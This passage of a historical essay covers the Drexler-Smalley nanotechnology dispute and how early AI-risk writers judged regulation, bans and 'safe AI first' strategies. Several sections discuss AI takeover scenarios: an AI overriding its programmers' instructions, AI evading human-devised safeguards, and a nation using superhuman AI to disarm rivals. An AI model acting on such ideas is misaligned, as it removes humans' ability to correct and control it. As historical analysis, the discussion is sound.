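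Drexler replied that he had not proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes bring molecules together in the right positions without them. The argument continued in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published on 1 December 2003. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where nobody could make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his factories would guide reactive molecules mechanically, without enzymes or water.

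By the end, Smalley was accusing Drexler of living "in a pretend world where atoms go where you want" (quoted in Khushf). He objected to the alarm as well as the chemistry, accusing Drexler and the people around him of frightening children with stories of self-replicating robots.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler did not defend. But living cells show only that molecular machines can work in warm, wet conditions, not that a dry factory could build hard materials such as diamond. Drexler had no experimental evidence that one could.

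The physicist Richard Jones, who studied molecular machines at the University of Sheffield, took an intermediate position. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he agreed with Drexler that it was best to start with soft, biological materials such as DNA. He thought it was completely unclear how anyone would get from those materials to hard machines, but he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. None of the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the letters had settled whether the technology was feasible.

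President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act two days after the letters appeared. Muehlhauser (2017) writes in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* that the national programme largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. He quotes the journalist Ed Regis, who thought that Drexler's critics had landed "what may be a decisive one-two punch" that December. Although a Nobel laureate's public contempt did not settle whether molecular manufacturing was possible, it gave officials a respectable reason to leave it out.

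### Four pages from the National Academies

The 2003 act required the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the NNI. The resulting report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), devotes four pages to whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. Open Philanthropy describes those pages in detail.

The committee reached no verdict on Drexler's work. It found the work hard to judge because it fell outside both ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which designs things people can build fairly soon. The committee did not identify a specific technical flaw in his calculations, but it did not accept them as a reliable guide to what future factories could do, because nobody could yet predict the range of chemical reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such systems. It recommended funding experiments that would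 connect the abstract models to real demonstrations.

Production speed matters a great deal to the case for arms control. In 2015 Drexler explained his estimate. If molecular parts one nanometre apart move at ten centimetres a second, 100 million of them pass a given point each second. He cut this to one million to allow for complications, and still calculated that a nanofactory about a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. Gubrud had suggested fifteen minutes.

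If the devices in a real factory ran a thousand times slower than that, making another factory would take more than eleven days, and starting two hours late would hardly matter. The committee's doubts about speed were therefore enough to undermine his most alarming scenario, the arms race, even if Smalley was wrong about the chemistry and molecular manufacturing was possible.

Jones also doubted that anyone could use nanofactories to produce large quantities of weapons quickly and cheaply. The price of a transistor covers its development as well as its materials, and he expected the same of nanofactories and their products. This is a good objection for the first factories, whose owners would want to recover their costs. It is weaker for a government that has already paid for the research and wants weapons rather than profits.

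### Why plan for something that might not work?

Drexler told Open Philanthropy that policy discussion should start fairly early, but that it was hard to imagine the ideas gaining political support until more people understood the technology and thought it feasible. Open Philanthropy likewise suggested that policy research might have little effect until there was more agreement on feasibility, and that it might be better to wait.

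The technology should be easiest to control early on, when governments have the least reason to believe the warnings. Any demonstration convincing enough to get a treaty started would also show rival countries that the technology was worth pursuing.

How much this matters depends on how much warning there would be. Most of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that someone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to miss a sudden advance, unless it happened in secret. If they are right, governments could wait. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar argument and gives the formation of commercial research companies as an example of a likely early sign.

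Phoenix was less confident about secret programmes. The notes from his 2014 interview with GiveWell record his response to the suggestion that outsiders would notice a new Manhattan Project because many leading physicists and chemists would stop publishing. He replied that a government would not necessarily need the leading ones, and that a secret team of less famous scientists might attract no attention. Waiting for visible progress is therefore a reasonable policy for open research but a poor one for military research, the kind Gubrud and Altmann most wanted to control.

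### Where the technology stands

Phoenix estimated in 2014 that the world was spending about $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing, excluding any secret projects. Open Philanthropy found that the organisations promoting it were small. The Foresight Institute had an income of $814,135 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which had co-sponsored the Monterey workshop, had $2,194. Jones thought that about £10 million a year for ten years would be enough to make progress. That was roughly fifteen times Phoenix's estimate of annual spending and about one per cent of the NNI's budget.

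Much more money went into research that might eventually be useful. Scientists have followed two main routes. On the hard route, they use scanning microscopes to move individual atoms, as IBM researchers did to spell out the company's name. On the soft route, they design molecules, often made of DNA, that fold or assemble themselves into a chosen shape.

Drexler favoured starting with the soft route. He imagined a three-dimensional printer that would work in liquid and build objects from biological molecules, with motors that moved its head about a nanometre at a time. People would use such printers to build better ones, and gradually move to harder materials and drier conditions. In his account, soft machines are difficult to design but fairly easy to make, whereas nobody can yet make hard ones, though they would be simple to design.

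Nobody has yet built a nanofactory, forty years after *Engines of Creation*, though interest continued for a time. Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Adam Marblestone, MIT Synthetic Neurobiology Group and MIT Media Lab* (2016) records a discussion of a recent workshop on molecular 3D printing and of what it would take to build such a printer. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) still described the technology as in its early stages in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*. They found that its uses were largely confined to specialised fields, that researchers had not formed a unified discipline, and that older, speculative papers often dominated the literature.

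### What did people concerned with AI learn from this?

Some of the people who studied this history were trying to build a new field. Luke Muehlhauser had run MIRI, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, before joining Open Philanthropy. In his case studies, he looked for earlier fields that resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016. He grouped molecular nanotechnology with another field that had grown unusually slowly, cryonics, which preserves people at low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

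Muehlhauser noticed that advocates in both fields had sought publicity before doing much technical work. This irritated scientists in neighbouring fields, because ideas without convincing evidence were getting more attention than their own research. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the publicity had raised a lot of money. The advocates made matters worse by writing dismissively about these scientists, who were their most natural source of recruits and research funds. The scientists then worked to keep them out. According to one cryonicist, who may have been biased, researchers who studied the effects of cold on living tissue threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

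Bioethics, another of Muehlhauser's cases, had a much easier start. American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, so philosophers and theologians could take it over with little opposition. He estimated that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s and probably helped transform it. Drexler's supporters lacked this advantage because chemists already had strong opinions about what molecules could do.

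Muehlhauser was very uncertain about these lessons. He acknowledged that doubts about feasibility might fully explain why both fields grew slowly, in which case being more polite would have made little difference.

Open Philanthropy quotes a report that many scholars of responsible innovation, who study how society can guide new technologies, regarded the Drexler-Smalley debate as a "cautionary tale" about concentrating on the distant future. Their moral is much harder for anyone worried about AGI to accept than Muehlhauser's lessons on how to study a distant risk, because it suggests leaving such risks alone. *A conversation with Miles Brundage 4 April 2014* (Beckstead 2014) records that the philosopher Nick Beckstead spoke to Brundage, then a doctoral student, to learn how the scholars' field related to possible catastrophes from AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

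When Drexler spoke to Open Philanthropy in January 2015, he observed that AI had a technical research agenda for safety and molecular manufacturing had none. Dario Amodei, then Open Philanthropy's scientific adviser and later the head of the AI company Anthropic, was present. Drexler thought that factory-style machines would not cause large accidents by themselves, and that the main difficulty would be getting institutions to ensure that people built only restricted ones. A sympathetic chemist therefore had little technical safety work to do, while a computer scientist who worried about AI could at least write a paper on how to make it safer.

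In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) recalled that for years one could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and said that by 2018 the reverse was true.

### Did alarm cause the exclusion?

Phoenix, the main source for this account, told GiveWell that scientists working on molecular manufacturing began to face career limitations in the mid-1990s. He blamed scepticism about the technology and the leaders of the NNI and the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association. He believed these leaders decided to oppose molecular manufacturing because they feared that its perceived risks might lead policymakers to cut funding for all nanotechnology.

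The dates fit only part of this account. Neither the NNI nor the alliance existed in the mid-1990s, and Joy's essay did not appear until April 2000. Some people had worried about grey goo since 1986, but the early career problems were probably due more to scepticism. Fear for the budget more plausibly explains what happened after 2000, when the NNI had a large budget to protect and Joy had made the dangers famous.

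Jones thought the technology had progressed slowly mainly because the science was hard, and he rejected the idea that opposition from business or other nanotechnologists had held it back. He estimated that funders had invested around £1 billion in scanning tunnelling microscopy, which the hard route depends on. He cited Don Eigler, whose work on moving atoms attracted investment until it failed to produce the advances people had hoped for. But Jones accepted that American science was so competitive and specialised that it discouraged grand visions like Drexler's.

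Both men had a stake in the answer, since Phoenix had spent years promoting the technology and Jones preferred a rival approach. But Jones's explanation fits other cases better. Recombinant DNA also caused alarm, but it became the basis of a large industry because the experiments worked. DNA nanotechnology grew for a similar reason, though it hadn't caused alarm. The chemist Ned Seeman worked on it for about twenty years with few others in the field, and many groups joined once the techniques could make impressive structures. The NNI's budget also grew despite the ETC Group's campaign.

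In his interview, Phoenix did not name a promising experiment that lost its funding because of alarm, and without one nobody can show that alarm held the technology back. There is better evidence that alarm hurt the governance proposals. Jacobstein himself said it hurt the Guidelines, and Phoenix's account of the NNI's leaders is believable for the years after 2000. Even there, fear is hard to separate from disbelief, because officials who thought nanofactories impossible had no reason to accept the political consequences of discussing their dangers.

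Early warnings can also do other harm. 80,000 Hours warned that careless early work on the risks might put other people off the subject, and that raising interest in a harmful technology might speed up its development. Drexler's supporters do seem to have put people off. They didn't speed up the technology, though perhaps only because so few chemists believed them.

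## What did early AI-risk writers conclude about regulation and bans?

Most early AI-risk writers opposed a ban on advanced AI, and some expected regulation to make matters worse. Bill Hibbard and James Hughes disagreed and wanted strong public control. Several of these writers knew the nanotechnology debate firsthand, and their arguments often resemble those of the Foresight drafters. Some of the resemblance comes from borrowing, and some from shared politics or the history of nuclear weapons.

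### Yudkowsky and the Foresight Institute

In April 2001 Yudkowsky was a 21-year-old research fellow at SIAI, which was less than a year old. On the 18th he told the Extropians' mailing list that a paper called "Friendly AI" was ready for comment. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, explained that he had planned a small companion to an earlier paper on building AI, but it had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of that paper.

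The Foresight Institute reported the news on its website in a notice titled *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*. The notice describes Yudkowsky as a Senior Associate, the institute's title for supporters who pledged regular donations. He hoped to discuss the paper at a Foresight gathering that weekend. Foresight's spring gathering that year included a group on the Singularity, the expected point at which intelligence greater than ours would transform civilisation. On 3 May Kurzweil's website published a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001).

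SIAI launched the full version of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) in June. It includes an endorsement from Drexler, then chairman of the Foresight Institute, who credited SIAI with starting to close one of the largest gaps in people's understanding of the future. Drexler praised the attempt to design a benevolent AI but did not mention the chapter on policy, so his endorsement is not evidence that he agreed with Yudkowsky about regulation.

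Yudkowsky told the journalist Declan McCullagh in an e-mail that he tried never to mention that people had mocked Einstein and Drexler, because crackpots liked to point this out. In the same e-mail, which Leitl (2001) forwarded as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, he forecast "a good chance" that the government would interfere and spoil the Singularity. He therefore distrusted government intervention before any government had proposed to regulate AGI.

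### Two sets of guidelines

SIAI also issued Guidelines on Friendly AI, about a year after the Foresight Institute first published its nanotechnology guidelines. Both documents asked developers to build in safeguards before the dangerous machine existed, but both came from small non-profits that could not compel anyone to comply.

Foresight's rules limited what a machine could do if it escaped or broke down, while SIAI's recommendations concerned how an AI should hold and correct its goals. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both parties really want fewer accidents. Programmers who believed that driving on the right was safer might tell a traffic-control AI to send cars to the right. An AI that took this as a fixed command would obey it even if the left turned out to be safer. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat the instruction as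 evidence of what the programmers were trying to achieve, so that it could discover their mistake and move traffic to the left.

He called this external reference semantics, because the AI's real goal lies outside its memory and the AI can be wrong about it. A related feature, causal validity semantics, required the AI to understand how people had made it, so that it could recognise their errors as errors. Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* summarises another safeguard, the "controlled ascent", in which the programmers would ask the AI to delay a hard takeoff (a very rapid rise in its intelligence) while they caught up with their work on its goals.

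Yudkowsky's approach to AI was very different from the broadcast architecture, which makes a constructor safe by giving it no plans of its own. He ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he expected such measures to fail as it improved. His Friendly AI would have full access to its own source code and would stay friendly because that was its goal.

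Yudkowsky cited the Foresight Guidelines as a contrast, so he knew of them by June 2001. He argued that an inspector could easily check whether a replicator's blueprint was encrypted and, with more effort, might check whether an AI had the recommended features. But nobody could check whether the programmers had deceived themselves when they told the AI what was good. SIAI may have taken the idea of publishing guidelines from Foresight, but the contents came from Yudkowsky's own theory of minds. He also did not share the Foresight drafters' expectation that their rules would grow into enforceable law.

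### A certain 20 per cent risk

Yudkowsky began his discussion of policy with Nick Bostrom's idea of an existential risk, one that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom had listed eleven sudden disasters of this kind in order of probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

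Yudkowsky thought people unused to such risks would treat them all as equally unacceptable and favour any plan meant to avoid them entirely. In his example, one plan has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of leaving humanity with a 90 per cent risk. The alternative carries a fixed 20 per cent risk. The first plan sounds better to someone who refuses to accept any risk, but its overall chance of disaster is 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.90), more than four times that of the alternative.

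The arithmetic is right, and it is a useful warning against judging a plan by its best outcome. But Yudkowsky made up the numbers to illustrate a mistake, so they are not evidence that attempting to ban AI would be a mistake. If the risk is 90 per cent after a failed ban and 20 per cent under the alternative, attempting a ban is the better choice when it has more than about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding. If the alternative carries an 80 per cent risk, that threshold falls to just over 11 per cent.

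Much therefore depends on how dangerous it would be to try to build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky later became far more pessimistic about this, and in March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems. His 2001 method of comparing risks is compatible with that conclusion, although he used it then to argue the other way.

### Why Yudkowsky opposed regulation

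Yudkowsky marked regulation with a minus sign in his table of contents. He believed the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. He thought that if Congress or a committee took over, it would enforce whatever its members found most plausible.

Yudkowsky had a low opinion of the safeguards that regulation would be likely to require. Nearly every proposal he had heard would make some safeguard impossible to break or remove, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought these proposals appealed to people who imagined that an AI would naturally want to dominate them. A legislator who thought this way would see the AI's ability to revise its goals as a loophole and close it. Yudkowsky considered that ability essential, because without it an AI could never correct its programmers' mistakes.

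Yudkowsky granted that a review board of eminent scientists might prevent a disaster if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, but he argued that it would also impose its ideas on all the more competent projects. He added that a committee unable to build an AI was unlikely to work out how to make one friendly. He also thought that official approval of any theory, including his own, would bring politics into a subject that still needed free argument.

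Compliance would also be hard to check. A government could order programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that work separately, but programmers who did not understand the idea would produce code that only looked modular. AI had a long record of similar failures, including systems advertised as having the architecture of the human brain that proved inferior to an earthworm's brain. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write a law that a court could apply and that would guarantee a Friendly AI. He preferred informal pressure from people who could consult lists of features and test problems but were free to judge each project for themselves.

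The point about checking is strong, because a rule requiring a particular feature does little good if the feature can be present and still not work. The argument about talented researchers is much weaker, for a reason Yudkowsky himself gave. He expected better computers to reduce the intelligence needed to build an AI but not the intelligence needed to make it friendly. Eventually, people who could not make an AI friendly would be able to build one. By then, a project's lead would no longer be evidence that its researchers understood safety.

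Yudkowsky also thought that if computing power became extremely abundant, humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects but not among a hundred. Suppose each project has a 2 per cent chance of neglecting Friendliness. The chance that none does is about 82 per cent with ten projects and about 13 per cent with a hundred. A government could improve these odds by licensing only a few projects, and its officials could do so without a theory of Friendliness. In his section on regulation, Yudkowsky considered only rules about how to design an AI, not rules about who could build one.

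### Why he thought relinquishment impossible

Yudkowsky also gave Bill Joy's proposal a minus sign. He distinguished technologies such as cloning from "catalytic" ones such as AI and nanotechnology. A ban on cloning could succeed even if a few secret clinics ignored it, because cloning would remain rare and hardly affect society, but a ban on a catalytic technology would fail as soon as any country or group developed it.

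Joy had written that "we" must give up these technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed because humanity was not united enough. If it were, it could more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, as a test case before he believed in a worldwide retreat from computing.

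Yudkowsky's argument is close to the Foresight drafters' argument about a 99.99 per cent effective ban, but he also explained why the number of evaders would grow. As computers became more powerful, AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually, he thought, an AI might even emerge by accident.

He also expected a failed ban to leave the world worse off. Research would move out of public view and to people less likely to care about Friendliness, and the theory would lose its academic audience. Meanwhile, faster computers would make AI easier to build by brute force. He doubted that campaigners for a ban would notice these effects, because he thought they mainly wanted to feel in control of a frightening situation.

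Yudkowsky's account of the campaigners' motives may be accurate about some of them, but it does not show that their policy would fail. The harm to safety research is also less certain than he suggested. A law against building an AI need not forbid papers about its goals, and the biologists who paused their recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s used the time to discuss precautions. He conceded that a ban would make sense if a few years' delay was worth letting an outlaw develop the technology first, but he doubted that it was, partly because he thought waiting would not make Friendliness any easier. Years of research might still produce a new theory, however.

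He gave a plus sign only to "selective support", which means choosing a technology one wants and trying to speed it up. A ban accomplishes little until it has enough political power behind it, whereas each new researcher or donor can help a preferred project immediately. SIAI followed this strategy by starting its own Friendly AI project and trying to persuade other developers to adopt the theory behind it.

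### Hibbard's reply

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made the most direct criticism. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that SIAI made a fundamental error by ignoring politics. He wrote that researchers might have good intentions, but they would not own the most powerful AIs, which would run on computers costing $5 billion rather than on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Corporations would design these AIs to make profits, and governments to gain political and military power.

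Hibbard expected the main ideas to come from individuals, but thought wealthy organisations would get them by reading the published research, hiring the researcher or buying the work. A government could also seize the work and forbid publication, which he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. He thought the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people.

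Hibbard therefore wanted a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI, with an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. His models were the laws that stop companies from selling dangerous cars and household chemicals or polluting the environment. In a message that Durant Schoon quoted in the same discussion, he also proposed that people who taught young AIs should be screened in the same way as those who control major weapons.

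Hibbard's second complaint was that SIAI's guidelines relied on terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so a company could define them to suit itself and claim to have followed every recommendation. Yudkowsky had argued against law because compliance is hard to check, but that objection applies just as much to guidelines that depend on the developer's own judgment.

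Yudkowsky answered within hours. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he wrote that very few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could give it values that represented humanity fairly, while anyone without that knowledge would lose control of the AI, whatever values they had intended. Corporations and governments fighting over an AI's values would therefore be "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

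He admitted that his theory was incomplete and that no rules he wrote could make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to write those rules themselves. He saw no way to force anyone to build a Friendly AI. He was prepared to treat AI as ordinary politics if it developed gradually and officials could understand the choices involved. But he expected an AI to improve itself very rapidly, and thought the first one to do so would decide the outcome.

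The two men disagreed largely about that forecast. According to Hibbard, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel pointed out during the discussion that a key difference was how quickly they expected the Singularity to develop. Governments would have time to learn from mistakes if it developed slowly, and fights over ownership would matter a great deal. If it came suddenly, the first team's competence would matter more than who owned its computers.

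Hibbard was right about ownership. Wealthy companies own the largest AI systems of the 2020s, and huge numbers of people talk to them every day. Yudkowsky's reply also contains a reason to regulate that he did not pursue. He wrote that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people with no real understanding might use them to produce an AI by brute force. Officials cannot easily judge whether an AI has good values, but they can much more easily identify a computer costing billions of dollars, and they could forbid reckless projects from using one.

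Hibbard drafted an enforceable regulation at SIAI's request, but he objected to what he called SIAI's "contempt for the democratic process", which reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. SIAI's theory changed over the next two years, but *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) criticized it for still discounting politics before the Singularity.

Nanotechnology may have helped start this quarrel, although Hibbard did not use it as an example. He mentioned a recent SIAI mailing list discussion about testimony before Congressman Brad Sherman's committee. He probably meant the House Science Committee's April 2003 hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology, where Kurzweil and Christine Peterson testified. The nanotechnology act that President Bush signed that December lists AI "which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns that the national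 programme should consider.

### Kurzweil and Hughes

Kurzweil wanted a compromise between Joy's position and no restrictions. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued for "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up particular dangerous capabilities while continuing to develop the rest of a technology. His example was the Foresight Institute's rule that developers should not build machines able to replicate in the natural environment. He thought that relinquishing whole fields would deprive people of their benefits and drive the research underground.

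Ray Kurzweil was fairly confident about defences against engineered viruses and hostile replicators. He argued that computer viruses had not destroyed the internet because programmers had kept producing countermeasures, in an industry with little regulation. But he doubted that this approach would work against strong AI, his term for AI with at least human intelligence, because a more intelligent opponent could find a way round any technical measure that less intelligent people had devised. He concluded that no absolute protection was possible. He hoped that in an open market, where people would accept or reject each small advance, AI would come to reflect their values.

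Market acceptance is a weak safeguard if Kurzweil was right about the danger. Customers can reject a product that annoys them, but they cannot easily recognise an AI that will become dangerous only when it is more capable. Fine-grained relinquishment is also harder to apply to AI than to nanotechnology. Nanotechnology developers could give up machines that replicate in the wild because factories do not need them. It is much harder to find a dangerous capability that AI developers could do without, because the general intelligence that makes an AI dangerous also makes it useful.

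James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, wanted governments to regulate dangerous technologies. In his essay "Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats", published in the collection *Nanoethics* in 2007, he rejected both Joy's relinquishment and the ETC Group's moratorium on nanotechnology research. After comparing genetic, molecular and information technologies with nuclear and biological weapons, he proposed a worldwide system to regulate the new technologies and make sure that poorer people could share the benefits.

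Hughes accepted that the political obstacles were large, but he thought people could build stronger international institutions over time. Yudkowsky treated the absence of a united humanity as a fixed condition. Both views have some historical support. Countries have created inspection agencies for nuclear materials and chemical weapons, but it took them decades, and several governments have evaded the rules.

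### From impossible to hard to enforce

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder wrote the book's chapter on nanotechnology, and Hughes also contributed. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people had to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group to cooperate, such as the voters of a country or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place.

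He thought strategies that needed everyone's cooperation were unworkable, and that those needing a majority were occasionally possible for people with decades to build a movement. In his view, halting a dangerous technology usually required unanimity and slowing it down required a majority, while speeding up a better one could be done locally. This left slightly more room for politics than he had allowed in 2001, because he now considered slowing a technology difficult rather than hopeless.

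The classification is useful, but whether a ban needs unanimity depends on how much the technology costs. If anyone could build a dangerous AI on a home computer, almost everyone would have to comply. If building one required a $5 billion machine like the one Hibbard described, only the organisations that could afford the machine would have to comply, and a few governments might be able to control them all.

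By 2010 SIAI was putting the objection more mildly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) mentioned Joy's call for global restrictions and replied that AI's enormous potential benefits, such as curing diseases, and its competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce". They still recommended Friendly AI as the main answer, but also wanted research on international cooperation to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

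Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong examined the race between countries to develop AI in a paper they summarised in 2011. They began with the history of nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so the Soviet Union was four years behind the United States even with the help of spies. That lead did not let the United States disarm its rival. But if AIs began to design better AIs, a country that was months ahead might make many generations of technical progress in that time, and might then be able to disarm even a nuclear power safely.

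A race would also encourage carelessness. The country that won would gain most of the advantage, while everyone would share the risk of an accident. Giving AIs more computing power would speed up their work but make it impossible for people to supervise them in detail. The countries most optimistic about the risks would therefore tend to lead. Shulman and Armstrong built a mathematical model in which the danger depended on the number of competitors, how much luck affected development times, how much speed a team could gain by taking risks, and how strongly each team preferred to develop safe AI first.

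Early AI-risk writers concluded that countries had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to reach. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large specialised equipment, but AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout each country. Punishing a country that cheated might also be impossible, because if it had secretly developed a superhuman AI, it could resist any sanctions. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that a country that gained a decisive advantage from early AI systems could use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

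Shulman and Armstrong were much more open to restraint than Yudkowsky, who dismissed any attempt at it. They thought that an outright ban would need strong evidence of danger in the near future, but that a less ambitious agreement could be very valuable if it ended the race. They described verification as an obstacle to overcome, whereas Yudkowsky saw it as a reason to choose another strategy.

Other writers remained sceptical. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who thought a global agreement on AI weapons would face the same insurmountable obstacles as nuclear disarmament. He also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might prevent the creation of advanced AI. The cadets and staff agreed it would not, because a foreign power would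 then be more likely to create it first.

Tomasik favoured cooperation. He thought robotic and nanotechnology weapons might be even better comparisons for AI than nuclear weapons, because governments could build them more secretly and use them more selectively. The treaties against biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers encouraged him. A friend warned him that writing about an AI arms race could start one by making governments take the possibility seriously. He judged this risk fairly small because films had already made the basic idea familiar. He also thought governments would be more likely to negotiate if they considered the problem decades in advance.

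### How much came from nanotechnology?

A citation shows that a writer knew of an argument, but not that it changed his mind. A similar conclusion without a citation is even weaker evidence of influence.

| Writer | View of regulation and bans | Use of the nanotechnology debate | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Against both | Cited: Joy, Drexler and the Foresight Guidelines | Psychology, nuclear weapons, distrust of government |
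| Hibbard, 2003 | Democratic regulation of AI | Absent from his argument | Product safety and pollution laws |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Narrow bans and an open market | Cited: a Foresight rule is his model | Computer viruses, free-market economics |
| Hughes, 2007 | Worldwide regulation | Cited: a main subject of his essay | Weapons treaties, social democracy |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Strategies that need unanimity cannot work | Parallel: he applies his own classification to nanotechnology | Political movements |
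| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | A restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce | Parallel: they cite only Joy | Competition, the benefits of AI |
| Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | Agreements valuable but hard to verify | Absent | Nuclear history, game theory |
| Tomasik, 2013 | International cooperation | Cited: Gubrud, Treder and Altmann | The Cold War, existing weapons bans |

Kurzweil is the clearest example of an opponent of broad bans who borrowed from Foresight, because he built a policy on one of its rules. Yudkowsky's case against relinquishment may also draw on the Foresight guidelines. He cited them in the same chapter, so he had probably read their argument about the 0.01 per cent who would ignore a ban. But he did not credit them for his version of the argument, and the idea was already common. American opponents of gun control had long said that if guns were outlawed, only outlaws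 would have guns. In the 1990s, opponents of government controls on encryption adapted the slogan to privacy.

The Extropians championed encryption, and their published principles praised "spontaneous order", meaning arrangements that arise without central direction. Many people on their mailing list distrusted government regardless of the technology. This distrust would explain why the Foresight drafters and Yudkowsky both preferred voluntary guidelines and doubted that bans could work, even if neither had influenced the other. Yudkowsky expressed the same attitude when he wrote that having a bright idea was a poor reason to demand power over other people.

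Hughes and Yudkowsky disagreed about regulation, and their politics explain the difference better than the nanotechnology debate does. Hughes also belonged to the transhumanist movement, and he had read Joy and followed the dispute over nanotechnology, but he concluded that the world needed more regulation. He was a social democrat who had criticised the movement's libertarians. If the nanotechnology debate had strongly favoured one answer, he and Yudkowsky should have ended up closer together.

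Nuclear history had a broader influence. Yudkowsky used it as his test case for relinquishment, Hughes used it as one of his models for regulation, and McGinnis based his pessimism on it. Shulman and Armstrong drew almost their whole framework from it. Some of the books they cite on catastrophic risk also discuss nanotechnology, but they did not use it as a comparison. This is surprising, because a nanofactory that needs no rare materials and can make both civilian goods and weapons resembles AI more closely than an atomic bomb does.

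Early AI-risk writers made little use of the work that would have helped them most. In 1997, Gubrud had treated AGI and nanotechnology as a single arms-race problem, but SIAI's 2010 paper and Shulman and Armstrong's summary cite neither him nor Altmann. Tomasik called Gubrud's paper an excellent overview, but cited it only sixteen years after it appeared.

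## Why did they prefer to build safe AI first?

In 2001, Yudkowsky recommended only one kind of policy, which was to choose a good technology and speed it up. He chose Friendly AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom soon reached the same conclusion. Both thought people should build a safe AI before anyone built a nanofactory, because the AI could protect them from nanotechnology, but nanofactories would do little to protect them from AI.

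### Changing the order instead of imposing a ban

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called the general approach differential technological development. It means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

Bostrom thought no ban could reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a little cheating does little harm, but a single breach could be fatal with replicators that can live in the wild. This is close to the Foresight drafters' argument, and Bostrom knew the nanotechnology debate well. Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom's paper cites both Drexler and Joy,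 and thanks Joy in its acknowledgments.

Under Bostrom's approach, a government only has to influence when a technology is developed, whereas a ban requires it to stop everyone from ever building it. He wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could attack with it. In biology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Even a few years' delay would be useful if the defenders were ready by the end of it.

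The approach also differs from speeding up technology in general, which would bring attacks and defences forward together. Bostrom thought that research that helped both equally would neither improve nor harm security, unless a responsible country did it and gained a lead over its enemies. This exception is risky because most governments consider themselves responsible, so each could use it to justify joining the arms race that Gubrud feared.

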